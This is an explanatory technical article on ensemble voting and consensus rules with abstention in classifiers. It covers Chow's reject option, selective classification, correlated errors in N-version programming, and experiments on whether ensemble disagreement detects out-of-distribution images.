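# Ensemble voting and consensus with abstention: when combined classifiers can detect adversarial or out-of-distribution inputs

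## What it means to vote and what it means to refuse

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a scanned character, to one of a fixed set of classes. An ensemble is a set of classifiers, called members, applied to the same input. Engineers combine classifiers partly because several imperfect ones together often make fewer errors than any one of them alone. They also do it so that the system can withhold its answer and pass the input to a person when the members disagree. A majority vote helps with accuracy, but by itself it never withholds an answer, since it returns a class for every input, including inputs that belong to none of the ensemble's classes.

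### What a classifier returns

Take a neural network that reads handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits it computes a score, and a final step called softmax turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_{10}}}.$$

These ten numbers are positive and sum to one, so people often treat them as probabilities. Some researchers object to this, as *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) acknowledges. The system returns the digit whose number is highest.

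When the network receives the letter K, it still answers with a digit, because it has no output for "none of these". Its ten probabilities must sum to one, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. A strange input won't necessarily produce ten low, nearly equal probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. With three classes, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of −8, −9 and −10. An input that fits every class badly can therefore get the same confidence as one that fits a class well.

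*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) attributed much of the trouble with unknown classes to this "closed nature" of the softmax layer. The paper's replacement, OpenMax, drops the requirement that the probabilities of the known classes sum to one. It uses the scores just before softmax to estimate how far the input lies from the training data, and can assign the input to an extra "unknown" class. OpenMax also resists adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier err) better than softmax does, though according to *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) it provides no robustness against those made with more sophisticated methods. A classifier without an "unknown" class needs another basis for refusing, and disagreement among several classifiers is an obvious candidate.

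### Building an ensemble and combining its members

Identical members would add nothing to an ensemble, so every method of building one makes its members differ. Bagging trains each member on its own random sample of the training examples, drawn with replacement, so some examples appear more than once in a sample and others not at all. Boosting trains the members in sequence, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier members got wrong. A simpler method, usually called a deep ensemble, is common with neural networks. It trains the same network several times, each time with different random starting values and a different random order of the training data (Ding, Cao and Luo, 2023, *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter*).

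There are two usual ways to combine the members. Voting returns the class that the most members predict. Averaging takes the mean of the members' class probabilities, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p^{(m)}$ for $M$ members, and returns the class with the highest mean. The two methods can disagree. If two members give class A a probability of 0.55 and a third gives it 0.10, with the rest going to class B, voting returns A by two to one, but averaging returns B because A's mean is only 0.40. Averaging keeps information about how confident each member was. However, it still assigns all the probability to the known classes, because the mean of several lists that each sum to one also sums to one.

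The classical argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter picks the correct one independently and with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and with enough voters it is almost certainly right. If the probability is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Critics of voting usually attack the independence assumption, with good reason, since members trained on the same data tend to have shared errors, meaning that several members give the same wrong answer for a common reason. The letter K violates a more basic assumption, that one of the options is correct. Every option available to a digit reader is wrong for a K, so adding readers cannot make the majority right.

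A consensus rule returns a class only if enough members of the ensemble agree. Otherwise it abstains and passes the input to a person or a fallback. The strictest version requires unanimity. A consensus rule uses the same votes as a majority rule but abstains when the members disagree too much. One can measure their disagreement on an input by counting dissenting votes or by calculating the divergence between their predicted probabilities.

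### From Chow's reject option to the selective classifier

Machines that can decline to answer predate modern neural networks. In 1957, C. K. Chow was studying devices that read characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Chow's paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), allowed the system to reject a character instead of identifying it. Each outcome carried a penalty, normally highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading. The best system was the one with the lowest expected penalty.

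Chow returned to the problem in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let the penalty be 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and $t$ for a refusal, and let $m(x)$ be the probability of the most likely class for the input $x$. The expected penalty is $1 - m(x)$ for answering and $t$ for refusing, so the system should refuse whenever $m(x) < 1 - t$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of two classes and a refusal penalty of 0.2, where the system answers only when one class has a probability above 0.8. The exact probability above that threshold doesn't affect the decision. Because each answer has at most a probability $t$ of being wrong, the error rate among the answers is also at most $t$.

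Refusals also remove correct answers. One of Chow's examples has two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves of equal width. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, a system that always answers is wrong on about 16% of inputs. By Chow's formulas, setting $t = 0.2$ reduces errors to about 4.5% of all inputs, but the system refuses about a third of inputs, and it would have answered roughly two in three of those correctly. As $t$ falls, the system loses more correct answers for each additional error it avoids. An input right at the threshold has a probability $t$ of being an error, so refusing such inputs loses four correct answers for each error avoided at $t = 0.2$, and ninety-nine at $t = 0.01$.

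All of this presupposes that the designer knows the classes and the statistics of the noise. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, wanted guarantees for the more usual case, in which a designer has only a sample of labelled examples. They introduced the name selective classification and defined a selective classifier as a pair $(f, g)$. The first part, $f$, is an ordinary classifier. The second, $g$, is a function that accepts an input ($g(x) = 1$) or refuses it ($g(x) = 0$); in their most general version it may also accept with some probability in between. Two quantities describe the pair. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective error is the error rate among those:

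$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}\, g(x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}.$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals one when the condition in the braces holds and zero otherwise. A system that answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 16 of the 800 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective error of 2%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) still uses the same pair and two quantities, applying them to language models. A consensus rule is also a selective classifier, in which $g$ is the number of members that agree.

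Usually $g$ compares a confidence score with a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the highest softmax probability as the score and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was 93.5% accurate. They chose thresholds for various target error rates on half of the held-out images and checked the results on the other half. With a 5% target, the system answered 96% of the test images and was wrong on 4.9% of those. With a 1% target, it answered 79% and was wrong on 0.9% of those.

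*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one whose score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. With a network that is 93.5% accurate, the ideal system could answer 93.5% of the inputs without error. Noisy labels and limited data are among the reasons real systems fall short, but the most important reason for ensembles is imperfect ranking. Rescaling the confidence scores to match observed frequencies hardly helps, since it leaves the order of the inputs much the same. Combining diverse models can change the order. In an experiment on six image and text datasets, Ding and colleagues kept almost all of the ensemble's improvement in selective error when they used it only on the half of the inputs where its members differed most, with a single member handling the rest, but lost almost all of the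 improvement when they used the ensemble only on the other half.

So disagreement is informative, at least on familiar data. The two formulas average only over in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source as the training examples. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source, and in most of the cases that matter here it belongs to none of the known classes. Ding and colleagues state that the usual objective of selective classification leaves OOD inputs out of the evaluation. A good score on that objective can therefore be misleading. Suppose a digit reader has a coverage of 80% and a selective error of 1%, and in use one input in ten is a letter. Of 1,000 inputs, 900 are digits, of which the system answers 720 and gets about 7 wrong. If it also accepts half of the 100 letters, it adds 50 wrong answers, and the error rate among its answers is more than 7%.

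### Ambiguous, unfamiliar and hostile inputs

A digit classifier has reason to refuse both a smudged numeral that could be a 4 or a 9 and the letter K, but the two refusals call for different evidence. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls the first ambiguity rejection and the second novelty rejection, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) makes the same distinction. Ambiguity arises where the classes overlap, so the input doesn't determine the answer, or where the chosen type of model is too simple to follow the true boundary between them. More training data fixes neither problem. Novelty arises where training data are sparse or absent, which can happen because the collection has a gap, a sensor is broken, or the world has changed since training.

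Most classifiers learn only how the class depends on the input. Hendrickx and colleagues conclude that such models support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection, because they hold no information about how common similar inputs were in training. They therefore classify disagreement within an ensemble as a sign of ambiguity. Members may well disagree on unfamiliar inputs too, if their decision boundaries extend in different directions where there was no training data. But ordinary training does not require this, and only experiments can show whether it happens in a given case.

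Adversarial examples are harder to categorize. Hendrickx and colleagues list them among the causes of novelty, which is fair if the alteration moves the input away from anything in the training data. But a 4 with a few pixels changed still has a correct class, which a person will often see at once, whereas no digit is correct for the letter K. Unlike a smudge, an adversarial example is also the result of a deliberate search. An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, can include the refusal rule in that search and keep altering the input until the ensemble members agree on a wrong answer. A rule that catches accidental oddities may be of little use against such an attack.

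### Measuring how well a system spots unfamiliar inputs

Coverage and selective error need a correct class for each answered input. For OOD inputs, researchers instead test whether a suspicion score, such as the disagreement among ensemble members, separates them from in-distribution inputs. Two measures of this separation are standard.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input as more suspicious than a random in-distribution one. Suppose four in-distribution digits receive scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD letters receive 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The letter has the higher score in ten of the twelve letter-digit pairs, since only the digit at 0.6 outranks the letters at 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A tied pair counts as half, which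 matters for voting because a count of five votes can take only a few values, so ties are common. Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a confidence score separates right from wrong answers on familiar data, but a high value on that task is not evidence that the score detects OOD inputs.

FPR@95 (false positive rate at 95%) is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower values are better. If the threshold that accepts 95 of 100 digits also accepts 40 of 200 letters, the FPR@95 is 20%.

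A detector can have a good AUROC and a very bad FPR@95. Suppose that 90 of 100 digits score below every letter and the other 10, all untidy, score above every letter. A random letter scores higher than a random digit nine times in ten, so the AUROC is 0.9. But to accept 95 digits, the system must accept five of the untidy ones, and any threshold high enough for that also admits every letter, so the FPR@95 is 100%.

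## Five classifiers and an unfamiliar image: a worked example

Suppose five classifiers sort photographs of fruit into apples and pears. Each is right on 80% of the photographs, and their errors are independent, so learning that one classifier has misread a photograph does not change the chance that another has. These assumptions are enough to calculate how a majority vote and two consensus rules perform. The example then shows what happens when the assumptions fail.

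### Independent errors

The chance that exactly $k$ of the five members are right is

$$P(k) = \binom{5}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{5-k}.$$

All five classifiers are right on 32.77% of photographs, exactly four on 40.96%, three on 20.48%, two on 5.12%, one on 0.64% and none on 0.03%. A majority vote is right when at least three classifiers are, which happens on 32.77 + 40.96 + 20.48 = 94.2% of photographs.

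A four-of-five rule returns a class whenever at least four members output it, even if it is wrong. The rule returns the right class on 73.73% of photographs and a wrong one on 0.67%, so its coverage is 74.4% and its selective error is 0.67/74.4, or 0.9%. A unanimity rule returns the right class on 32.77% and a wrong one on 0.03%, so its coverage is 32.8% and its selective error is 0.1%.

The improvement is steep because the odds from independent votes multiply. When the members split 3–2, the majority is right four times as often as it is wrong, so it is no more reliable than a single member. When they split 4–1 the ratio is 64 to 1, and when they all agree it is 1,024 to 1. But if unanimity is required, the ensemble abstains on about two thirds of the photographs, and a majority vote would have answered more than nine in ten of those correctly.

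An accuracy of 80% per member does not alone guarantee any of this. Bax (2021), in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*, proved that if an odd number $m$ of classifiers have an average error rate $p$ below one half, their majority vote can have an error rate as high as $2p\,(1 - \frac{1}{m+1})$. For the five fruit classifiers that is 33.3%, worse than using one of them alone. This worst case arises when exactly three members err together on a third of the photographs and nobody errs on the rest. A four-of-five rule would then make no errors, since every wrong majority is a 3–2 split. If instead all five members err on the same 20% of photographs, every vote is unanimous, and all three rules answer everything with an error rate of 20%. Disagreement then reveals none of the errors, even though the members are as accurate as in the first case.

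### Errors that all five members share

Real ensembles usually fall in between. Suppose every pear in the training photographs was green, but 5% of the photographs the ensemble classifies after training show red pears, which all five members classify as apples. On the other 95%, the members err independently, as before. The table gives the results for 10,000 photographs.

| Rule | Selective error, independent errors only | Answered, with 5% shared errors | Right | Wrong | Selective error, with 5% shared errors |
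|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5.8% | 10,000 | 8,950 | 1,050 | 10.5% |
| Four of five | 0.9% | 7,568 | 7,004 | 564 | 7.5% |
| Unanimity | 0.1% | 3,616 | 3,113 | 503 | 13.9% |

Unanimity still makes the fewest errors over all 10,000 photographs, but it now has the highest selective error. All 500 red pears pass every rule because all five classifiers agree on the same wrong label. Requiring five votes instead of four removes only 61 errors but also 3,891 correct answers, so those 500 errors make up a larger share of the answers that remain.

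A 4–1 split is now the most reliable result. Its majority is wrong 1.5% of the time, compared with 13.9% for a 5–0 split and 20% for a 3–2 split, because a single dissenting vote rules out a red pear. Under Chow's penalties of 1 for an error and 0.1 for a refusal, the best policy would be to answer only on 4–1 splits and refuse on 3–2 and 5–0 splits.

Unanimity has a higher selective error than the four-of-five rule once shared errors exceed about 0.5% of photographs, and a higher one than the plain majority vote once they exceed about 3%. Adding members of the same kind raises the selective error of unanimity further. Ten members all agree on about 15% of photographs, and a third of those answers are wrong. With twenty members, more than four in five unanimous answers are wrong. A majority vote improves as the ensemble grows, but its error rate cannot fall below the 5% of photographs that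 all members get wrong.

The red pears also reduce each member's accuracy from 80% to 76%, but correcting for this does not change the order of the three rules. If the members are right on 84.2% of the other photographs, each is back to 80% overall, and the selective errors are 7.9% for the majority vote, 6.3% for four of five and 11.1% for unanimity.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect outside machine learning. In one example, a laboratory test is used to determine whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, with a positive result indicating Britain. The two origins are equally likely, and the test is wrong 30% of the time, but 1% of pots are made from clay that gives a positive result 90% of the time regardless of origin. If every result is positive, the probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five tests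 and then falls back towards 50%, because the unusual clay becomes the likelier explanation. By their formula, twenty positive results out of twenty leave the probability at about 62%, whereas fourteen positives and six negatives raise it to 99.8%. They connect this with a Talmudic rule that required a court to acquit a defendant it had unanimously condemned.

Gunn and colleagues also applied the calculation to police line-ups, and concluded that if 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. A critical blog post, also called *Too good to be true*, objected that the paper contains no data on real line-ups and that the result depends on the model's assumptions. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the red pears. A small share of errors common to all the classifiers can make unanimity less reliable, but that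 share has to be measured for each ensemble.

Classifiers' errors can also be partly correlated. As a rough rule, according to *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013), a large collection of classifiers whose errors have a pairwise correlation of $\lambda$ behaves much like $1/\lambda$ independent ones. In the fruit example the correlation is exactly one sixth, so even a huge ensemble would behave like only about six independent classifiers.

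Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derived a limit for voters who judge proposals good or bad and whose judgements combine a common component with an individual one. If each voter is right with probability $p$ and the correlation between the underlying judgements is $\rho$, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

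as voters are added, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.6$, which is about the average they measured between freely downloadable language models of different families, the limit is about 14%, compared with 20% for a single voter. They also found that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a divided vote if the voters' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for problems on which a whole panel of language models is unanimous and wrong, and which no check based on agreement can flag. The size of the effect in the fruit example is not far-fetched either: in *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), 13.4% of the unanimous answers that language models gave to one set of medical questions were wrong.

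### A photograph of neither fruit

The five members now receive a photograph of a tennis ball. Each must classify it as an apple or a pear, so at least three will output the same label. The vote returns "apple" whether three members output "apple" or all five do. The program that receives this answer cannot use it to distinguish a split vote from a unanimous one, or the tennis ball from a real apple.

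A vote that reports only the winner discards information the members have already produced. The ensemble could also record the split and refuse to answer when the result is 3–2. But this warning is only as reliable as the members' tendency to disagree about tennis balls, which their accuracy on apples and pears does not determine.

Suppose each classifier independently picks apple or pear with equal probability when a photograph shows neither. The five then split 3–2 on 62.5% of such photographs, split 4–1 on 31.25%, and agree on 6.25%. Requiring unanimity would mean abstaining on nearly all of them, while the four-of-five rule would mean abstaining only on the 3–2 splits. Even in this favourable case, disagreement is an unreliable warning because the classifiers also disagree on ordinary fruit. With independent errors, they split 3–2 on 25.6% of apples and pears. Using the number of dissenting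 votes as the suspicion score gives an AUROC of only 0.72.

A tennis ball is round and yellowish green, and all five classifiers may have learned that round green things are apples. Suppose each calls it an apple with a probability of 0.9. They are then unanimous 59% of the time, compared with 33% for real fruit. The AUROC falls to 0.34, worse than guessing, because the classifiers agree more often on the tennis ball than on the fruit they were trained to recognise. When the vote is 5–0, recording the split raises no alarm, and a unanimity rule returns "apple" just as a majority vote does.

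Both probabilities are invented, and only experiments with photographs of unknown classes can show how often real ensembles disagree. An engineer might still hope to make the favourable case more likely by building the members separately, so that they don't learn the same mistakes.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers had the same hope for N-version programming, in which several people or teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The versions run side by side, and a voter outputs the majority result. If the versions fail independently, two of them will very rarely fail on the same input. By the 1980s, some safety systems already required consensus between two versions and had a safe fallback for disagreement. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnected if the outputs of two programs differed by more than a threshold,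 and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed.

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. To be admitted, each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program so that they would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

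Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs eight failed.

To find out whether chance could explain this, Knight and Leveson took each program's observed failure rate $p_i$ and calculated the probability that two or more of the 27 would fail on the same input if failures were independent:

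$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j).$$

With $n$ inputs and $K$ observed coincidences, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{K - nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}}.$$

Under independence, $z$ would exceed 2.33 in only one in a hundred such experiments, but it was 100.51. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of coincidences at 127, about a tenth of the number observed. The post adds that the normal approximation behind the test is questionable for such rare failures, but the gap is far too large for this to matter.

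About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, but computer rounding makes this false in borderline cases. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, and forgot that this angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Programmers could make these mistakes without copying each other. The common faults linked programs from both universities, and the students gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest.

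The result annoyed some proponents of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several former students. Around 1990 Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the objections at length. Avizienis had called the programming process "casual" and the students "classroom programmers", and considered the task too small to allow much diversity. The critics pointed to their own study of six programs, which found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the critics had never tested whether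 failures were independent. One of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in a NASA study of 20 programs that did test for independence and also rejected it.

Another objection, from Mark Joseph, was that coincident failures do harm only if the programs produce similar wrong outputs, since otherwise the voter finds no majority and outputs nothing. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no output has also failed, and that by this standard, a program that aborts on every run is perfectly reliable. In selective classification terms, Joseph was talking about selective error, and they were insisting that coverage matters too. Joseph's argument is stronger when a safe fallback exists, as with the railway signals. It doesn't apply to the fruit classifiers, because with only two classes, members that err on the same input always give the same wrong answer.

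Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics suggested. They rejected the hypothesis that versions of one small program failed independently, and warned against reliability estimates that assume independence, but they did not conclude that voting is useless. According to the figures in their reply, a single version failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, and a group of three failed on about 0.004%. Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17, even though the failures were correlated.

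In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. They accepted 48 programs, in three programming languages, and ran them on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a given circle, the programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

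Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three, and 68% of the possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But more than half of the single-program average comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and any two sound partners outvote it. The shared mistake was harder to outvote, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

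In a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when they combined programs from twelve language models on 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs achieved only 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed. The programs' failures coincided even more strongly on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary inputs.

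## Image-classifier ensembles tested on photographs of unknown classes

In a 2022 test on nine sets of unfamiliar images, disagreement among neural networks, used alone, detected photographs of unknown classes less well than a single network's uncertainty did. This contradicted many researchers, who had expected networks to disagree often on photographs that belong to none of their classes and had proposed disagreement as a way to detect them. Later results are more mixed, but they give little reason to prefer disagreement to simpler scores from the same ensemble.

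### Why researchers expected disagreement

Much of the expectation that ensemble members will disagree on unfamiliar inputs goes back to *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which proposed deep ensembles as an easy way to measure a network's uncertainty. All members learn from the same examples, and training pushes them towards the same answers on those examples. The argument is that training doesn't constrain their answers on very different inputs, so their different random starting values should lead them to disagree there.

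To test their method, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed ensembles images of unknown classes. Networks trained on handwritten digits received letters, networks trained on photographs of house numbers received photographs of objects, and networks trained on dogs received photographs of other things. In each case the measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the averaged prediction. For class probabilities $p(1), \dots, p(K)$, entropy is

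$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k) \log p(k).$$

The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. On unknown classes, it rose as the ensemble grew.

This was good evidence that ensembles are less overconfident than single networks, but entropy measures total uncertainty, of which disagreement is only one part. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined disagreement separately and used it mainly to pick out example images. Of the letters, the ensemble members agreed most about I, which looks like the digit 1.

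Researchers still commonly expect ensemble members to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, write that members agree near the training samples and diverge far from them. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) also relies on this expectation, using disagreement among five networks as its main signal for sending an image to a radiologist.

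### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts

Let $p_m(k)$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$, and let $\bar p(k)$ be the average over the $M$ members. Replacing the first $\bar p(k)$ in the entropy formula with this average gives

$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} p_m(k)\log \bar p(k).$$

Subtracting the average entropy of the members leaves

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_m(k)\log\frac{p_m(k)}{\bar p(k)}.$$

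The inner sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one list of probabilities lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the member's probabilities equal the average. The right-hand side is therefore the members' mean divergence from their own average, which is a natural definition of disagreement $D$. Rearranged, the equation becomes

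$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{entropy of the average}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{D}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Many papers call $D$ the mutual information, and others call it the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Both groups often treat average member entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, and disagreement as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

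*JUCAL* (2026) describes two extreme cases. In one, every member spreads its probability evenly over the classes. In the other, each member gives all its probability to one class, and each class is chosen by an equal number of members. The table applies these cases to four classifiers of apples and pears, using natural logarithms, and adds an intermediate case.

| Members' probabilities for "apple" | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
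|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 for each fruit in all three rows, so a rule that uses only the average treats them alike. A photograph too blurred to tell an apple from a pear might produce the top row. If deep ensembles behave as expected, a tennis ball should produce something like the second row.

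The table also shows that the more uncertain the members are individually, the less they can disagree, because the entropy of the average cannot exceed $\log K$. Disagreement $D$ also cannot exceed $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of members. For five classifiers and 200 classes, disagreement can reach at most 1.61, while the entropy of the average can reach 5.30.

### Five networks and nine sets of unfamiliar images

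Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested the two parts separately in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Averaging the five networks' predictions reduced the classification error from 19.0% to 16.3%.

They then used nine sets of images from outside the 200 classes. One contained similar classes from the rest of ImageNet. Others contained everyday objects, plants and animals, textures, microscope images of bowel cancer, frames from colonoscopy videos, and random noise. ImageNet-O was deliberately difficult, because its creators selected images that a trained ResNet classified with high confidence. The table gives averages over all nine sets, and the figures for one network are also averaged over the five ensemble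 members used individually.

| Suspicion score | Networks | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low top-class probability | One | 0.845 | 66.6% |
| Entropy | One | 0.860 | 62.1% |
| Energy | One | 0.886 | 47.7% |
| Low top-class probability of the average | Five | 0.867 | 63.5% |
| Entropy of the average | Five | 0.882 | 58.0% |
| Average member entropy | Five | 0.881 | 57.5% |
| Disagreement | Five | 0.835 | 78.8% |
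| Average energy | Five | 0.902 | 43.4% |

Disagreement did worst on both measures, even though it required five networks. On the plants and animals, it accepted 90% of the unknown images at the standard threshold, compared with 59% for the entropy of a single network. Choosing at random would accept 95% of them.

The limit on disagreement explains much of this. On most unfamiliar photographs, each member spread its probability over many classes, which left little room for the members to differ. Suppose five networks each divide their probability evenly over the same 50 classes for a photograph of an unknown plant. The entropy of their average is 3.91, but their disagreement is zero. Now suppose they receive a photograph of a husky, which is one of their classes. Three members give "husky" a probability of 0.9 and "malamute" 0.1, and the other two do the reverse. The entropy of the average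 is 0.68, but the disagreement is 0.36. Entropy therefore correctly ranks the plant as more suspicious than the husky, while disagreement reverses the order.

The exception was ImageNet-O, where disagreement did best. Xia and Bouganis suggest that each member was confident on these images, which allowed the members to contradict each other. They cite a similar result in machine translation, where disagreement detected when models confidently copied an unfamiliar sentence instead of translating it. Disagreement may therefore serve as a backup when the members' own confidence is misleading, provided they are not all misled in the same way.

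### Why the ensemble still helped

If disagreement between members detects unfamiliar images poorly, the ensemble's advantage over a single network needs another explanation. Xia and Bouganis propose that each member's entropy acts as a separate detector. The five detectors make mistakes on different images, so averaging their outputs cancels some of the mistakes, just as averaging class probabilities cancels some classification errors.

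The average member entropy supports this account. It excludes disagreement between members, yet its mean FPR@95 was slightly lower than that of the full entropy (57.5% against 58.0%). Including disagreement improved detection on the textures, but on most of the other sets it made little difference or made detection worse.

Xia and Bouganis also argue mathematically that if each member's score is rescaled into a probability that the image is unfamiliar, the averaged probability has a log loss no higher than the members' average log loss. This does not guarantee an improvement at any particular threshold. On random noise, for example, the entropy of the averaged prediction had an FPR@95 of 65.8%, slightly worse than the average of 64.8% for a single network.

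If the explanation is right, averaging a better score should give a better detector. Xia and Bouganis chose the energy score, which uses the scores $z_k$ that a network computes just before softmax:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Higher energy means a more suspicious input. Unlike softmax, energy depends on the overall level of the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.4, while scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same class probabilities but an energy of 7.6. An input that scores low for every class can therefore look suspicious even if one class scores well above the others.

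Averaging the energy scores of the five members gave the best mean FPR@95, 43.4%. But most of the improvement came from using energy instead of entropy. A single network with the energy score reached 47.7%, better than five networks with entropy, using a fifth of the computation. On the microscope images, switching from entropy to energy reduced a single network's FPR@95 from 41% to 10%.

None of the scores worked well on the similar ImageNet classes, where each accepted at least 80% of the unknown photographs. Energy even had a lower AUROC than entropy there. The averages in the table are therefore unreliable for an operator who expects unknown objects that resemble the known ones.

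### Disagreement when the members are equally uncertain

Disagreement might still be useful if it provided information beyond the members' own uncertainty. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this on a larger collection of networks in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They built thirteen ensembles of five networks, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and each ensemble used a different network design.

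The unfamiliar data in this study still belonged to the known classes. Some test sets were new photographs collected by the same procedure as the originals. Another, CINIC-10, had the ten CIFAR-10 classes but took its images from ImageNet. Others contained the original photographs with blur, fog and similar corruptions. The study therefore tests changes in how familiar objects look, and does not directly test objects from unknown classes, such as the tennis ball.

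Abe and colleagues mainly measured disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes. With this measure, the uncertainty of a prediction is $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p(k)^2$, and it splits in the same way as entropy:

$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m) + \text{variance}.$$

The members disagreed more on the shifted photographs overall. But the difference almost disappeared when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted photographs for which the members' average uncertainty was the same. The remaining difference was a few percentage points at most or was not statistically significant.

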